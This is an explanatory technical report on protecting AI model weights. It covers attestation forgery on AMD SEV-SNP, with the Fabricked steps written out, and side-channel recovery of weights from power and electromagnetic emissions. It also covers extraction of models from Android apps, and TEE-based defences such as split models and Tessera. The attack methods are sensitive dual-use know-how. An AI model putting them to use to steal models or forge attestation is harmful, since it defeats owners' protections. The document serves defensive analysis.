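In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) at ETH Zurich found a way to forge AMD's attestation reports without an interposer or a stolen key. They assume an attacker who controls the hypervisor and the motherboard's start-up firmware, known as UEFI. AMD's design treats both as untrusted, so SEV-SNP should withstand this attacker.

AMD's server processors consist of several pieces of silicon connected by a network called Infinity Fabric. Its routing tables determine whether a request goes to memory or to a device such as a network card. The AMD Secure Processor sets the routes for memory, and the UEFI sets the routes for devices. The UEFI should then have the secure processor lock the tables.

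The attack takes advantage of two mistakes. The secure processor didn't check that the tables were locked before it started SEV-SNP. And when the secure processor wrote to memory, the network consulted the device routes first. The researchers combined them as follows:

1. They altered the UEFI so that it skipped the lock command and the message that start-up was complete. The server started normally with its tables unlocked.
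2. As SEV-SNP started, the hypervisor added a device route covering the addresses of the reverse map table, which records who may use each page of memory.
3. The secure processor tried to fill that table with safe values, but the network sent its writes to a device address where nothing received them.
4. The hypervisor restored the normal routes. The table still held the attacker's values, which allowed the hypervisor to change it at will.

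With control of the table, the hypervisor could write to the page where the secure processor keeps a virtual machine's settings. The page is encrypted, so, as in DDRop, the researchers overwrote the debug setting until it happened to decrypt to "on". This took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds over 1,006 runs. The hypervisor could then use AMD's debug commands to read and change the virtual machine's memory. The virtual machine had already passed attestation and couldn't detect the change.

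To forge a report, they started an approved virtual machine and saved the ciphertext of its measurement. They then started an altered one and overwrote its measurement with the saved copy. The secure processor signed the false value every time. Like DDRop, this attack involves no stolen key that could be revoked, but it needs only software.

The researchers tested one Zen 5 processor on one motherboard, and had no suitable hardware to test Zen 3 or Zen 4. They didn't test Intel's TDX, whose equivalent checks are secret. Some motherboards accept only firmware signed by their maker, which would stop many customers from installing an altered UEFI. But SEV-SNP doesn't verify that this protection is in place, and a large cloud company may design its own boards.

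ETH Zurich told AMD about the flaw in August 2025, and Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers made it public in April 2026. AMD recorded it as CVE-2025-54510, told the researchers that it could be mitigated, and took on coordinating the patches. Schlüter and colleagues propose a firmware fix in which the secure processor checks the lock, or sets it itself, and then rebuilds its memory map before starting SEV-SNP. They couldn't tell whether correcting the routing order would require a new processor. A patch protects a model owner only if the key service rejects older firmware, so the owner has to raise the minimum version in the key-release policy.

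*BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes a related attack made public in May 2026. The attack changes the addresses of devices inside the processor and makes the secure processor write values that the attacker controls. Giersfeld and colleagues report that AMD accepted the attack as within SEV-SNP's threat model and issued a security advisory.

### When an attestation key leaks

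If a manufacturer learns that a thief has extracted the attestation key from one of its processors, it adds that processor's certificate to its revocation list. Key services that download the new list will reject every report signed with the key, forged or not, and the processor's owner will need a replacement.

A forged attestation is hard to detect because its signature is identical to a real one. Attestation certificates usually belong to a single processor, so a key service can check whether that processor appears to attest from two networks at once, requests the model key more often than its server restarts, or is missing from the owner's list of machines. But a careful thief who controls a listed server needs only one successful request, which would look like an ordinary restart.

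A key service that accepts any genuine processor is only as safe as the weakest one in the world, because a thief can buy that processor and extract its key at leisure. A model owner with 200 servers at known customers is much safer accepting only those 200 processors, since the thief must then extract a key from one of them.

A flaw in the hardware design affects every processor of that model. An attacker who uses it to extract a key leaves no mark on the certificate, so the manufacturer can't list the compromised machines. Revoking every certificate for that model would also cut off the honest customers who use it.

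When an attacker steals secrets from a processor, manufacturers try to recover with new firmware. The update fixes the vulnerability and gives each processor a new attestation key, and key services stop accepting the old one. This works if the attacker can't calculate the new key from the stolen secrets. AMD's chain of version keys was meant to guarantee that, but Shen and Qin defeated it on EPYC Milan, in work they reported to AMD in January and April 2026. A Milan server that was attacked before an update can install the update, correctly report the latest version, and still have a key that the attacker knows.

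Manufacturers can also be slow to mark a machine as unsafe, because doing so disrupts their customers. According to a timeline by the security commentator behind Unmitigated Risk, some vulnerable SGX machines kept trusted status in 2022 for months after researchers disclosed the flaws. A model owner can set a stricter policy than the manufacturer's and reject a whole processor generation, but then customers with those processors can't run the model.

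### Tying a report to a place

Several proposals add evidence about where a machine is or who looks after it. In *TEE Anchor*, an organisation endorses its own machines so that a client can check that a report came from one of them. *TEE Anchor* argues that diverting a connection to another machine is dangerous only if that machine is somewhere physical attacks are feasible, and that endorsement by a trustworthy organisation rules this out. Endorsement is a good defence against that kind of diversion, but it doesn't help against an attack like Fabricked, which an administrator could carry out in a well-guarded building. The client therefore has to trust the organisation's software staff as well as its guards.

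AMD lets cloud companies sign attestation reports with a key that identifies the company instead of the individual processor. The model owner then knows which company enrolled the machine, but may be unable to detect when the same processor appears in two places.

Timing can give a rough limit on distance. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a machine returns a signed answer in *t* milliseconds, its distance in kilometres is at most about

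200 × t ÷ 2

A six-millisecond answer therefore puts the machine within about 600 kilometres. It could be much closer, because producing the signature may have taken much of that time. The timing might show that a server hasn't moved to another continent, but it can't show whether the server has moved from a data centre to the warehouse next door. The check also fails if a thief has the attestation key, because a computer near the verifier can then sign the answer.

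A list of approved processors is the most practical of these measures for a customer's own servers. However, the key service must first obtain the genuine identifiers, a problem that participants in the IETF's discussions have also raised. If the customer supplies them, a dishonest customer can include a processor whose key it has already extracted. The owner could have the server's manufacturer record them at the factory and send them directly. Even then, the list identifies only the processor, not what someone has since attached to its memory.

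ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, recommends tying the decryption of sensitive data to attestation, but doesn't treat attestation as a substitute for trust in the provider. It advises users who face attackers of this kind to avoid shared infrastructure run by providers they can't trust, and to use confidential computing as an additional protection on dedicated hardware. A company that rents servers can follow this advice by changing provider, but a model owner whose customer insists on using its own server room can only decide whether to deliver the weights.

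## Can weights be recovered from power use or electromagnetic emissions?

If the owner delivers the weights, the accelerator multiplies them by the customer's data, and the numbers it multiplies slightly affect its power draw. An operator who measures that power, or the electromagnetic field around the chip, can sometimes work out the numbers without reading any memory or link. Researchers have recovered hundreds or thousands of weights from small devices this way. But Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues wrote in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) that they knew of no attack that had recovered every layer of a trained network of realistic depth. The short keys that protect the weights are much easier to recover.

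### How correlation analysis finds a secret number

Each bit in a chip is a high or low voltage. Switching a wire or storage cell between the two takes a small burst of current, and leaving it unchanged takes much less. Replacing 0000 with 1111 therefore draws more power than replacing it with 0001. The changing current also produces an electromagnetic field, which a small probe near the chip can pick up.

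Attackers predict power use from one of two counts. The Hamming weight of a value is the number of ones in its binary form, so 27 (11011) has a Hamming weight of 4. The Hamming distance between two values is the number of bits that differ. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, write that Hamming weight usually fits a value travelling between parts of a chip. Hamming distance fits a register (a small storage slot inside the processor) when a new value overwrites an old one.

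To find a secret weight, the attacker needs to know the inputs, which is easy for a customer who runs the model on their own data. The attack has four steps:

1. Run the model on many known inputs and record the power each time.
2. For every possible value of the weight, predict the Hamming weight or distance for each input.
3. Calculate the correlation between each set of predictions and the recordings. It ranges from −1 to 1, and is close to 1 when the two rise and fall together.
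4. Keep the guess with the highest correlation.

Suppose a chip multiplies a secret weight by five known inputs. The power readings in this example are invented and have arbitrary units:

| Input | Measured power | Ones in the product if the weight is 3 | If it is 5 | If it is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 13.8 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 18.1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 15.7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
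| 9 | 18.4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| **Correlation with power** | | **0.99** | **0.26** | **0.62** |

The best guess is 3. The attacker doesn't need to know how much power each 1 bit draws, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. But a weight of 6 would fit just as well as 3, since doubling a binary number adds a zero at the end and leaves the number of 1s unchanged.

Real networks add up many products, and the chip stores a running sum as it goes:

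sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼ · xⱼ

Here *w*ⱼ is the next weight and *x*ⱼ is its input. Once the attacker knows the earlier weights, they can calculate the previous sum, so *w*ⱼ is the only unknown. Adding a known sum usually also breaks ties like the one between 3 and 6. BarraCUDA tested about 35,000 possible values for each 16-bit weight. Recovering nine weights one at a time therefore takes about 315,000 guesses, compared with about 8 × 10⁴⁰ for all nine together.

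### Architecture is easier to recover than weights

A model's architecture is the number, type and size of its layers. Each layer produces a burst of activity with its own length and shape, so an attacker can often see where one layer ends and the next begins. Qaiss and colleagues note that even the built-in power readings a processor makes available to software can reveal an architecture, though they may be too coarse to reveal weights.

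TPUXtract, an attack on Google's Edge TPU accelerator for cameras and other small devices, recovered the settings that define each layer of a model but not the weights. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) later used methods like these to find individual layers in its recordings.

A competitor could learn something from a secret architecture, but would still have to train a model that uses it. Many architectures are public, and the attacks on weights generally start from a known architecture.

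Power use can also reveal users' inputs. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, describe an experiment in which researchers reconstructed input images from an accelerator's power use without knowing the model's weights.

### From microcontrollers to GPUs

In 2019, Batina and colleagues recovered the architecture and weights of small networks on microcontrollers, the simple processors in appliances and sensors. The chips ran at 20 and 84 MHz and did one calculation at a time, so each multiplication was fairly easy to isolate. Other researchers then attacked FPGAs, chips whose circuits a customer can reconfigure. Their targets included a commercial AI design that its maker had encrypted.

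GPUs are harder to attack this way because they do many calculations at once and their timing varies between runs. BarraCUDA was the first physical side-channel attack to recover weights from a GPU, according to its authors. It targeted two of NVIDIA's Jetson computers, which run AI in robots and cameras.

The researchers first studied an identical device. They disassembled NVIDIA's software to learn the order in which it summed products, then ran models with known weights to find when each weight affected the signal. On the Jetson Nano, they removed the heat sink and held a probe between two capacitors. Recording took ten days, and the analysis took about six minutes per weight. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and recommended preventing physical access, which a model owner can't do on a customer's premises.

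In Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), *Kraken*, the researchers attacked Tensor Cores, the GPU circuits that do most of the arithmetic in large models. GPU threads run in groups of 32 called warps, and a single Tensor Core instruction in their test multiplied the same weights by 16 different inputs. BarraCUDA had predicted the power of only one thread, so the others added noise. Kraken instead adds the predicted changes for all 16 inputs:

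P = HD₁ + HD₂ + … + HD₁₆

where HDᵢ is the Hamming distance between the old and new running sums for input *i*. Parallel work on the same weight then strengthens the signal. A network also reuses each weight at different times, and combining three of those moments identified one weight after only about 10,000 recordings.

| Attack | Chip and model | What it recovered | Recordings | Main simplification |
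|---|---|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Nano, EfficientNet-B0 image classifier | 9,564 parameters in two layers | Up to 20 million | Random, untrained weights |
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Orin Nano, same classifier | 316 parameters in one layer | Up to 3 million | Random, untrained weights |
| Kraken | Jetson Orin Nano, two-layer image network | All 288 weights in the first layer | About 100,000 on average | Specially chosen inputs |
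| Kraken | RTX 4090 graphics card, Llama 3.2 1B language model | Rankings for single weights | 2 million | Seven preceding weights already known |

Kraken's paper also gives an average of 300,000 recordings for the Jetson attack, so the exact improvement is unclear. The attack needed chosen inputs because each stored result combined four weights. Setting three of the four inputs to zero left only one weight to guess. An attacker can do this in the first layer of an image network but can't directly set the inputs to deeper layers, which come from earlier layers. A language model converts each piece of text into a fixed list of numbers before its first layer, so its users can't choose those inputs freely either.

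For the language model, the researchers placed an antenna 100 centimetres from the graphics card, behind glass. They took one weight from each of three matrices and ranked 5,106 possible values for it. The correct values ranked first, fifth and twelfth. They describe this as a proof of concept that isn't yet practical. The antenna also picked up how many tokens the model generated, which is much easier to detect than the weights.

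Kraken's authors argue that an attacker may not need every weight. Many developers adapt an open model with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 weights, a typical small LoRA (of rank 8) has

2 × 8 × 2,048 = 32,768

extra weights, compared with about 4.2 million in the matrix. That is a much smaller target, but still more than 100 times the 288 weights Kraken recovered from the Jetson, and a model has many such matrices.

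### Why a network is harder to extract than a key

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, which shares three authors with BarraCUDA, argues that attacks on a few weights are little evidence of whether anyone could steal a whole network. Qaiss and colleagues simulated an unrealistically strong attacker to separate basic limits from measurement problems. For each input, the attacker received the noise-free Hamming weight or distance of every running sum. They then recovered the weights one by one, from the first layer to the last.

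| Target | Layers | Secret values | Noise-free recordings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES encryption key | Treated as one | 16 bytes | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image classifier | 8 | About 550,000 weights | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 image classifier | 11 | About 9.7 million weights | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 image classifier | 21 | About 11 million weights | More than 200,000 |

The classifier figures are for a working copy about as accurate as the original. Recovering every bit of the weights was much harder, and 150,000 recordings were not enough even for the small classifier.

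Rounding is one cause. The models used 16-bit floating-point numbers, which are spaced 0.0078125 apart between 8 and 16. If a running sum is 8 and the next product is 0.001 or 0.003, the chip stores 8 either way, so the attacker can't distinguish the two weights on that input. This happens more often as the sum grows.

Correlation analysis also needs values that vary between inputs, and deep layers provide fewer of them. A cipher makes its data look more random at each step, while an image classifier gradually discards details that don't help it decide what is in the picture. Many values in its deep layers are always zero or nearly constant. Real images worked better than random ones because they produced more varied values in those layers.

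Errors can spread because the attacker uses each recovered weight to calculate what comes next. If the true weight is 3 and the attacker chooses 6, an input of 3 gives them a sum of 18 instead of 9, and they predict the next weight from that wrong sum. Wrong weights in one layer also give them the wrong inputs for the next layer.

In a deep network, an early mistake could ruin everything recovered after it, but the simulations suggest that small errors do less damage. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, rounding made more than 80% of the running sums correct again within a few additions. Many networks also replace negative results with zero, which removes some errors. These effects explain how an inexact copy can work as well as the original, but they don't solve the problem of the lack of variety in deep layers.

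Realistic noise made the attack much harder. Qaiss and colleagues estimated BarraCUDA's noise level by simulating an attack on random weights and finding the level that gave results consistent with BarraCUDA's. At that level, the simulated attack recovered about 86% of the first layer's weights and 76% of the second's exactly, but the attacker was given the correct earlier weights. When they attacked a trained network without this help, using 12.24 million recordings, they recovered 33.9% of the first layer's weights exactly and only 1.74% of the second's.

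A partial copy can still be useful, because an attacker who recovers the early layers can keep them and retrain the rest. In these tests, retraining the rest needed less data than training the whole model from scratch.

### How far the results extend to large models

An attacker can use the same recordings to recover every weight, because each run of an ordinary network uses all the weights. BarraCUDA predicted that deeper layers would need the same number of recordings. The simulations contradict this and suggest that depth matters more than size. VGG-11 has about 18 times as many weights as the small classifier but needed only four times as many recordings. ResNet-18 has only slightly more weights than VGG-11, yet ten times as many recordings were not enough.

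For VGG-11, the number of recordings needed to approximately recover a layer rose from 500 for the second layer to 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 for the next three. This rough doubling looks unlikely to continue, even within VGG-11. Doubling for each of the remaining six layers would give 320,000, while 20,000 recordings produced a copy with full accuracy, although the two figures measure success differently. The 31-digit number that the same doubling would give for GPT-3, a language model with 96 layers, therefore looks doubtful too.

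The computation needed for an attack grows with the number of weights. The failed ResNet-18 attack took about 2,400 GPU-hours, or 0.8 seconds per weight. At that rate, a trillion weights would take about 25,000 years on one GPU. A large company or government could divide that work among thousands of GPUs, but the estimate assumes noise-free recordings and is based on a method that failed on a 21-layer network.

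None of these studies extracted weights from a data-centre accelerator. The Jetson Nano has one streaming multiprocessor, the block of a GPU that runs threads, and the Orin Nano has eight. An H100 has more than 100. BarraCUDA predicts that an attacker would need to scan these blocks individually, and might need several probes if a model kept them all busy.

Better attacks than the simulated ones may also be possible. The simulations used image classifiers with floating-point weights, not language models or integer weights. Qaiss and colleagues say integers might be easier to recover because they avoid floating-point rounding, and many models now use lower-precision weights. Kraken's improvement over BarraCUDA shows that predicting a GPU's power use more accurately can greatly reduce the number of recordings an attack needs. On this evidence, full extraction from a large model is unproven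 and probably very resource-intensive, but not impossible.

### Why the keys are still exposed

The same method is well suited to a short key. A 128-bit AES key has 16 bytes, and an attacker can guess each one separately:

16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses

compared with 2¹²⁸ for the whole key. AES also mixes its data thoroughly, so predictions from a wrong guess soon stop resembling the measurements. An attacker who gets most of the key can try the remaining possibilities on the encrypted file.

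In 2016, Moradi and Schneider used electromagnetic measurements to break the encryption that protects configuration files on several generations of Xilinx FPGAs. Those files are closely comparable to encrypted weights, since a customer has both the ciphertext and the chip that decrypts it. Kraken also cites attacks that recovered AES keys from a greater distance.

An attacker who controls an inference machine has many chances to take measurements while its keys are in use. Decrypting a terabyte of weights under one key takes 62.5 billion AES operations, one for each 16-byte block, and the attacker knows the ciphertext that goes into each. The attacker can also request as many signatures from the machine's attestation key as they like.

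The figure of fewer than ten recordings comes from a noise-free simulation. A server processor encrypts data in fast, dedicated circuits while doing a lot of other work, so a real attack would need many more. Even so, an operator who recovers the model key does not have to extract the weights layer by layer or deal with rounding errors.

### Masking, shuffling, noise and shielding

Masking splits each secret into random parts. Suppose a chip works with remainders after division by 256 and the secret weight is 3. The chip could store it as 200 and 59, which add up to 259, or 3 after the division. To multiply by 5, it handles the parts separately:

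200 × 5 = 232 mod 256

59 × 5 = 39 mod 256

232 + 39 = 15 mod 256

The result is correct, but the chip never handles the number 3 directly. It splits the weight into two new parts for each run, so the power used for either part alone reveals nothing about the weight. An attacker can combine measurements of both parts, but needs more recordings.

Masking a whole network at least doubles the number of multiplications, and steps such as replacing negative values with zero are harder to mask. Kurian and colleagues write that effective masking usually requires changes to the hardware, so owners can't add it to an Edge TPU. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey that found masking computationally infeasible on the small microcontrollers that run AI in sensors. None of these papers measured the overhead of masking on a large accelerator.

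Shuffling performs the multiplications in a random order, so the attacker doesn't know when the chip will use a particular weight. If a weight could appear at any of nine moments, its correlation at each one falls to about a ninth. The number of recordings needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the correlation, so the attacker needs about 81 times as many, unless they can combine the nine moments. Existing shuffling methods assume that a chip does one calculation at a time, so they are poorly suited to GPUs and TPUs.

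Kurian and colleagues found a way to protect a real Edge TPU without changing the hardware. They trained several versions of each model layer that all worked with one another, then picked a version at random for every run. A recording could therefore come from any of several sets of weights.

They measured the result with a standard leakage test, which compares recordings made with a fixed input to recordings made with random inputs:

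t = (μ_f − μ_r) / √(σ_f²/N_f + σ_r²/N_r)

Here μ is the average signal, σ² its variance and N the number of recordings, for fixed (f) and random (r) inputs. A value of *t* above 4.5 counts as detectable leakage. In a small two-layer network, using two versions of each layer cut the second layer's peak *t* from 312 to 101. The first layer's peak barely changed, from 155 to 152, because its signal depends heavily on the input, which this method doesn't hide.

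With this protection, the small network took up to 5.57 times as long to run and needed up to 4.33 times as much storage, depending on the number of versions. Protecting just two layers of a larger image classifier made it 3.17 times slower but only 4% bigger. Accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point.

With eight versions deliberately made more different, *t* fell below 4.5 for most of the second layer's signal. But that test used only 20,000 recordings, and *t* grows with the square root of the number of recordings. BarraCUDA used up to 20 million, which would raise *t* for the same leakage by a factor of about 32. The researchers who tested the defence looked for detectable leakage and didn't try to extract the weights, so the defence makes an attack harder by an unknown amount.

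Adding electrical noise also increases the number of recordings an attacker needs. In the simulations, doubling a low level of noise raised the number needed to make a working copy of the small classifier from about 200,000 to 400,000. An operator with unlimited time can average much of the noise away by taking more recordings, as Kraken did by repeating each input 500 times.

Metal shielding can block the signals that Kraken's antenna picked up, so it protects against someone in the next room. It does little against the operator, who can open the case and put a probe beside the chip, unless opening the case destroys the keys. None of the papers gives a measured cost for shielding.

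These defences are more practical for keys than for weights. The circuit that decrypts the model is small and runs mainly while the weights load, so a chip maker could mask it without slowing inference. The model's owner can also encrypt the weights in one-megabyte pieces, each under its own key. For a one-terabyte model, this cuts the AES operations per key from 62.5 billion to 62,500. But the machine would then use its wrapping key a million times, once for each piece's key, so the wrapping key would still need masking.

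## How are models protected on phones, robots and other devices in the field?

On many phones and robots, an attacker can get the model by unpacking an app or reading ordinary memory. An attacker would record a chip's power use millions of times only if simpler methods like these failed.

The attacker often owns the device and can practise on spare copies. If the device works offline, it has to store its own key, and the model owner may not know how many devices are running the model. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes how the face-recognition company Face++ licensed its models to app developers. An offline licence cost $50,000 to $200,000 a year and covered any number of devices, which Face++ could not count. With an online licence, each device had to identify itself to Face++ first.

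On most small devices, the processor and the accelerator share the same memory chips, unlike in a data-centre server. Naskar loaded three small models on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an NVIDIA computer for robots. A second program, run with administrator rights, copied every byte of the models' weights from the shared memory without exploiting any software flaw.

### Surveys of Android apps

*SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found about 16,500 model files in 210,000 Android app packages, and 48.81% of the files were unencrypted. Many apps contained the same models, and among the roughly 3,000 distinct models, 33.83% were unencrypted. In their 2026 review of attacks on devices, Tsiatsikas and colleagues list 48.81% as a success rate for extracting models, next to the sample of 210,000 apps, but the percentage refers to model files, not apps.

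Sun and colleagues had earlier examined 46,753 apps from three app stores and found 1,468 that included models. To detect encryption, they measured how random each file's bytes looked, since encrypted data looks almost perfectly random. In 602 of the apps with models, or 41%, the models were not encrypted. Only 26% of the Google Play apps with models protected them, the lowest share among the three stores, compared with 66% in the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant.

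An older survey by Xu and colleagues (2019), which Nayan and colleagues summarise, counted models in Google Play apps.

| Survey | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 211 models from 16,500 apps | 19.2% encrypted |
| Sun and colleagues | 1,468 apps with models | 41% unprotected |
| Sun and colleagues | 6,522 models in those apps | 65% unprotected (the paper prints 77%) |
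| Nayan and colleagues | About 16,500 model files | 48.81% unprotected |
| Nayan and colleagues | About 3,000 distinct models | 33.83% unprotected |

The surveys used different stores and units, so the table doesn't show whether protection has improved. Nayan and colleagues found that the unprotected share in their collection rose between 2020 and 2023. All three surveys cover only Android.

Sun and colleagues contacted 12 large companies and heard back from five. One had not realised that its models could leak, and two said they had no practical way to protect theirs.

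### Why encrypting the file is not enough

Encryption stops someone from simply unpacking the app and copying the model. Decryption is also quick, taking Nayan and colleagues 0.02 seconds for a one-megabyte model on a Pixel 6 phone. But the app then puts the decrypted model in ordinary memory, where the phone's owner can read it with standard tools for inspecting running programs.

Sun and colleagues tried this on 82 apps that appeared to encrypt their models. They got the model to run in 29 and captured it from 18 of those (62%, though the paper prints 66%). Other apps used the same models with the same protection, so the 18 captures exposed the models of 347 apps. In 12 of the 15 captures they describe in detail, the researchers copied the model as the app freed the memory that held it, because the app had not erased it first. Erasing it would have blocked only that method, since an attacker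 can also copy the model while the app is using it.

One loan app encrypted each model, packed the files together and encrypted the package again. The researchers still found the decrypted models in memory, because the app had to remove every layer of encryption before using them.

Nayan and colleagues had much less success with the same tool, recovering no complete, usable copy of any of the ten encrypted models they tried. Some apps resisted inspection, and others would run the model only with a local bank account or a phone number from a particular country. The tool also had trouble identifying where a model began and ended in memory. These obstacles hinder a survey of many apps more than a thief who wants one particular model and can open the necessary account. File encryption therefore makes mass theft harder but offers little protection against a determined attacker.

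A thief may be able to use a model without extracting its weights. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe DeMistify, a tool that finds the part of an app that runs the model and writes a script to operate that part, bypassing licence checks if necessary. It made the models in 1,250 of 1,511 apps reusable.

Developers also compile models into a compact form that can run but can't easily be trained further or studied. This protection is weak. Another tool in the review, REOM, converted 92.6% of 244 compiled models back into an editable form.

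### TrustZone and secure enclaves

A phone could decrypt the model somewhere that apps and the main operating system can't read. Most Arm-based phones have TrustZone, which divides the processor's work between a "normal world", where Android and its apps run, and a "secure world" with its own small operating system. Each memory request is marked with the world that sent it, and the hardware blocks normal-world requests for secure memory. Even someone with full control of Android should not be able to read a model in the secure world. But standard TrustZone leaves that memory unencrypted, so cold-boot attacks and taps on the memory bus still work.

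Many phones also have a dedicated security processor. Apple's Secure Enclave is a small processor inside the main chip, and Google's Titan M2 is a separate chip. These processors store keys and use them for short operations, such as unlocking the phone's storage. They can protect a model's decryption key but are far too small to run a large model. Like a hardware security module in an ordinary server, they can't protect the weights once the main processor has decrypted them.

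The secure world has more memory, but every byte it reserves is unavailable to other apps. The largest model that Sun and colleagues describe capturing was only 20 megabytes. A language model with seven billion parameters, stored at four bits each, needs

7 × 10⁹ × 4 ÷ 8 = 3.5 × 10⁹ bytes

or 3.5 gigabytes. On a phone with eight gigabytes, reserving that much would leave 4.5 for everything else. Naskar points out that the reservation is also wasteful, because the accelerator works on only a small piece of the model at a time.

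Speed is the other limit, because the secure world usually can't use the GPU efficiently. In Sun and colleagues' survey, 54% of the apps with models relied on GPU acceleration. Giving the secure world control of the GPU requires new hardware or a lot of extra trusted software, and any flaw in that software could expose the model.

### Keeping some layers inside

Many researchers have therefore proposed splitting the model, so that a TEE such as TrustZone's secure world runs a few sensitive layers and the ordinary GPU runs the rest. Tsiatsikas and colleagues list 15 such designs from 2019 to 2025. An early example, DarkneTZ, lets the developer choose which layers to hide.

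The exposed layers can help an attacker replace the hidden ones. In a freeze-and-retrain attack, the attacker keeps the exposed layers fixed and trains new layers in place of the hidden ones, as Qaiss and colleagues did with partly recovered networks. This is easier if the developer started from a public model, since the attacker can start with the public version of the missing layers. In one study in the review, researchers identified the public models that developers had used to build models in real Android apps.

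The data passing between the two parts can also reveal hidden weights. Suppose a hidden layer computes

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and the attacker can see both its inputs and its output. The inputs (1, 0) give *w*₁ directly, and (0, 1) give *w*₂. An attacker who can't choose the inputs can solve the equations from any two independent observations. A purely linear layer with 4,096 inputs needs about 4,096 observations, which a phone could produce quickly. Non-linear steps inside the protected part make this harder but do not rule it out.

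Users' data can also leak when a model is split between a device and a cloud server. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers reconstructed recognisable images from the data passing between the two, after as many as 42 layers of processing.

One answer is to disguise the exposed weights. ShadowNet transforms them before giving them to the GPU, and the TEE reverses the effect on the result. In a simplified version, the secret weights 3 and 6 could each be multiplied by a secret 7, so that the GPU holds 21 and 42. For inputs 5 and 1, it returns

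21 × 5 + 42 × 1 = 147

and the TEE divides by 7 to get the correct answer, 21. The GPU never sees the real weights, but the second is still twice the first. An attacker with a similar public model could look for the same ratios and work out the secret multiplier. ShadowNet also adds random noise, which makes such comparisons harder.

Small devices store model weights as whole numbers that share a scale factor. With a scale of 0.02, for example, the stored numbers 50 and −25 represent weights of 1 and −0.5. TSQP, a 2025 design, hides only the scale, so it needs very little secure memory. The exposed whole numbers could still resemble those of a public model, so TSQP includes a step to reduce the similarity.

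Another approach is to split the model into exposed and hidden parts before training. GNNVault, which is for models that work with networks of connected data, trains the exposed part on public data and a smaller hidden part on private data. TEESlice also makes the split before training, but for other kinds of model. Someone who copies the exposed part gets nothing learned from the private data, so this is a stronger defence than hiding layers of a finished model. It suits a developer who adapts a public model, but is little use to a company that wants to keep its whole model secret.

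The hidden part must still keep its intermediate results out of open memory, or an attacker could use the equations above. TBNet does this by combining the two parts' results inside the TEE and releasing only the final answer.

It is hard to tell how well these designs would withstand an independent attacker, as the review includes 44 papers on defences and only 17 on attacks. The designs are also difficult to use in practice. Nayan and colleagues reproduced ShadowNet's results on the models from its own paper, but setting it up took so much manual work that they did not get to test models from real apps.

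### Tessera

Naskar's design, Tessera, protects the whole model without reserving a large block of memory. The weights stay encrypted in shared memory, and a circuit decrypts each piece on its way into the accelerator's small on-chip memory:

1. The developer encrypts the weights under a random model key. They then encrypt that key, together with a fingerprint of the approved app's signing certificate, under a public key that belongs to one device.
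2. The device's security processor recovers the model key with a private key stored in its fuses. It checks which app is asking and passes the key to the decryption circuit over a private connection.
3. When the accelerator requests 64 bytes of weights, the circuit uses AES to compute a mask from their address while the memory is still fetching the ciphertext.
4. The circuit combines the two, and the plaintext goes into on-chip memory that the main processor and other devices can't read.

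The mask depends only on the key, the address and a number specific to the model, so the circuit can compute it without waiting for the data. On the three computers Naskar tested, computing a mask took 4.2 to 16.8 nanoseconds and fetching data from memory took 38.7 to 71.6 nanoseconds, so the mask should always be ready first. Only combining the mask with the data would then add delay, about two clock cycles for every 128, for a projected loss of about 1.6% of memory bandwidth.

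Naskar had no chip to test, so the encryption was timed on ordinary processors as a stand-in for the proposed circuit. Naskar's claim that Tessera needs up to 32 times less memory traffic than the encryption in AMD and Intel processors is misleading. Naskar assumes that those processors must fetch a whole 4,096-byte page to decrypt any part of it, but they encrypt memory in much smaller units.

The design addresses four attacks. Someone who freezes the memory chips or taps the bus gets only ciphertext. A malicious device can't read the accelerator's on-chip memory. A program that interrupts the model finds the memory already erased. An attacker who moves the encrypted key to another app fails the identity check.

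Naskar excludes fault injection, side channels and opening the chip. These exclusions matter greatly when the attacker owns the device, because all of the protection depends on the private key in the device's fuses. Jacob and colleagues' voltage attack recovered comparable secrets from AMD processors.

Tessera also doesn't detect changes to the encrypted weights. If an attacker flips a bit in the ciphertext, the same bit flips in the decrypted weight, which could make a robot misidentify what it sees. Naskar calls this the most important gap to close before production and suggests adding authentication tags and a tree of hashes, which would increase memory traffic.

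The encryption scheme needs correcting. AES produces 16 bytes at a time, so every 64 bytes of weights need four different masks. The published formula provides only one counter value for all four and leaves no room for others. Using one mask four times would let an attacker cancel it out, as with a reused IV. Counting 16-byte blocks would solve this but reduce the largest model the scheme can handle from 256 to 64 gibibytes. The masks also depend on physical memory addresses, which a device normally assigns only when it loads the model. The developer therefore couldn't encrypt the file in advance unless every device loaded it at the same addresses.

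### Weights fixed in silicon

Li (2025), in *The Immutable Tensor Architecture*, proposes building the weights into the chip's circuits, so that there is no stored copy to read. A general-purpose multiplier has to accept any weight, but a circuit for one fixed weight can be much simpler. To multiply by 0.375, for example, it can add a quarter of the input to an eighth of it, since

0.375 × x = x/4 + x/8

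Dividing by four or eight in binary just shifts the digits, which needs no logic, so a single adder is enough. The chip would do most of the model's arithmetic, and an ordinary computer would handle the attention step, in which a language model relates each word to the earlier text.

Li estimates that this would raise the cost of stealing a model from about $2,000 to more than $50,000. The thief would have to strip the chip layer by layer, photograph it with an electron microscope and reconstruct the circuits.

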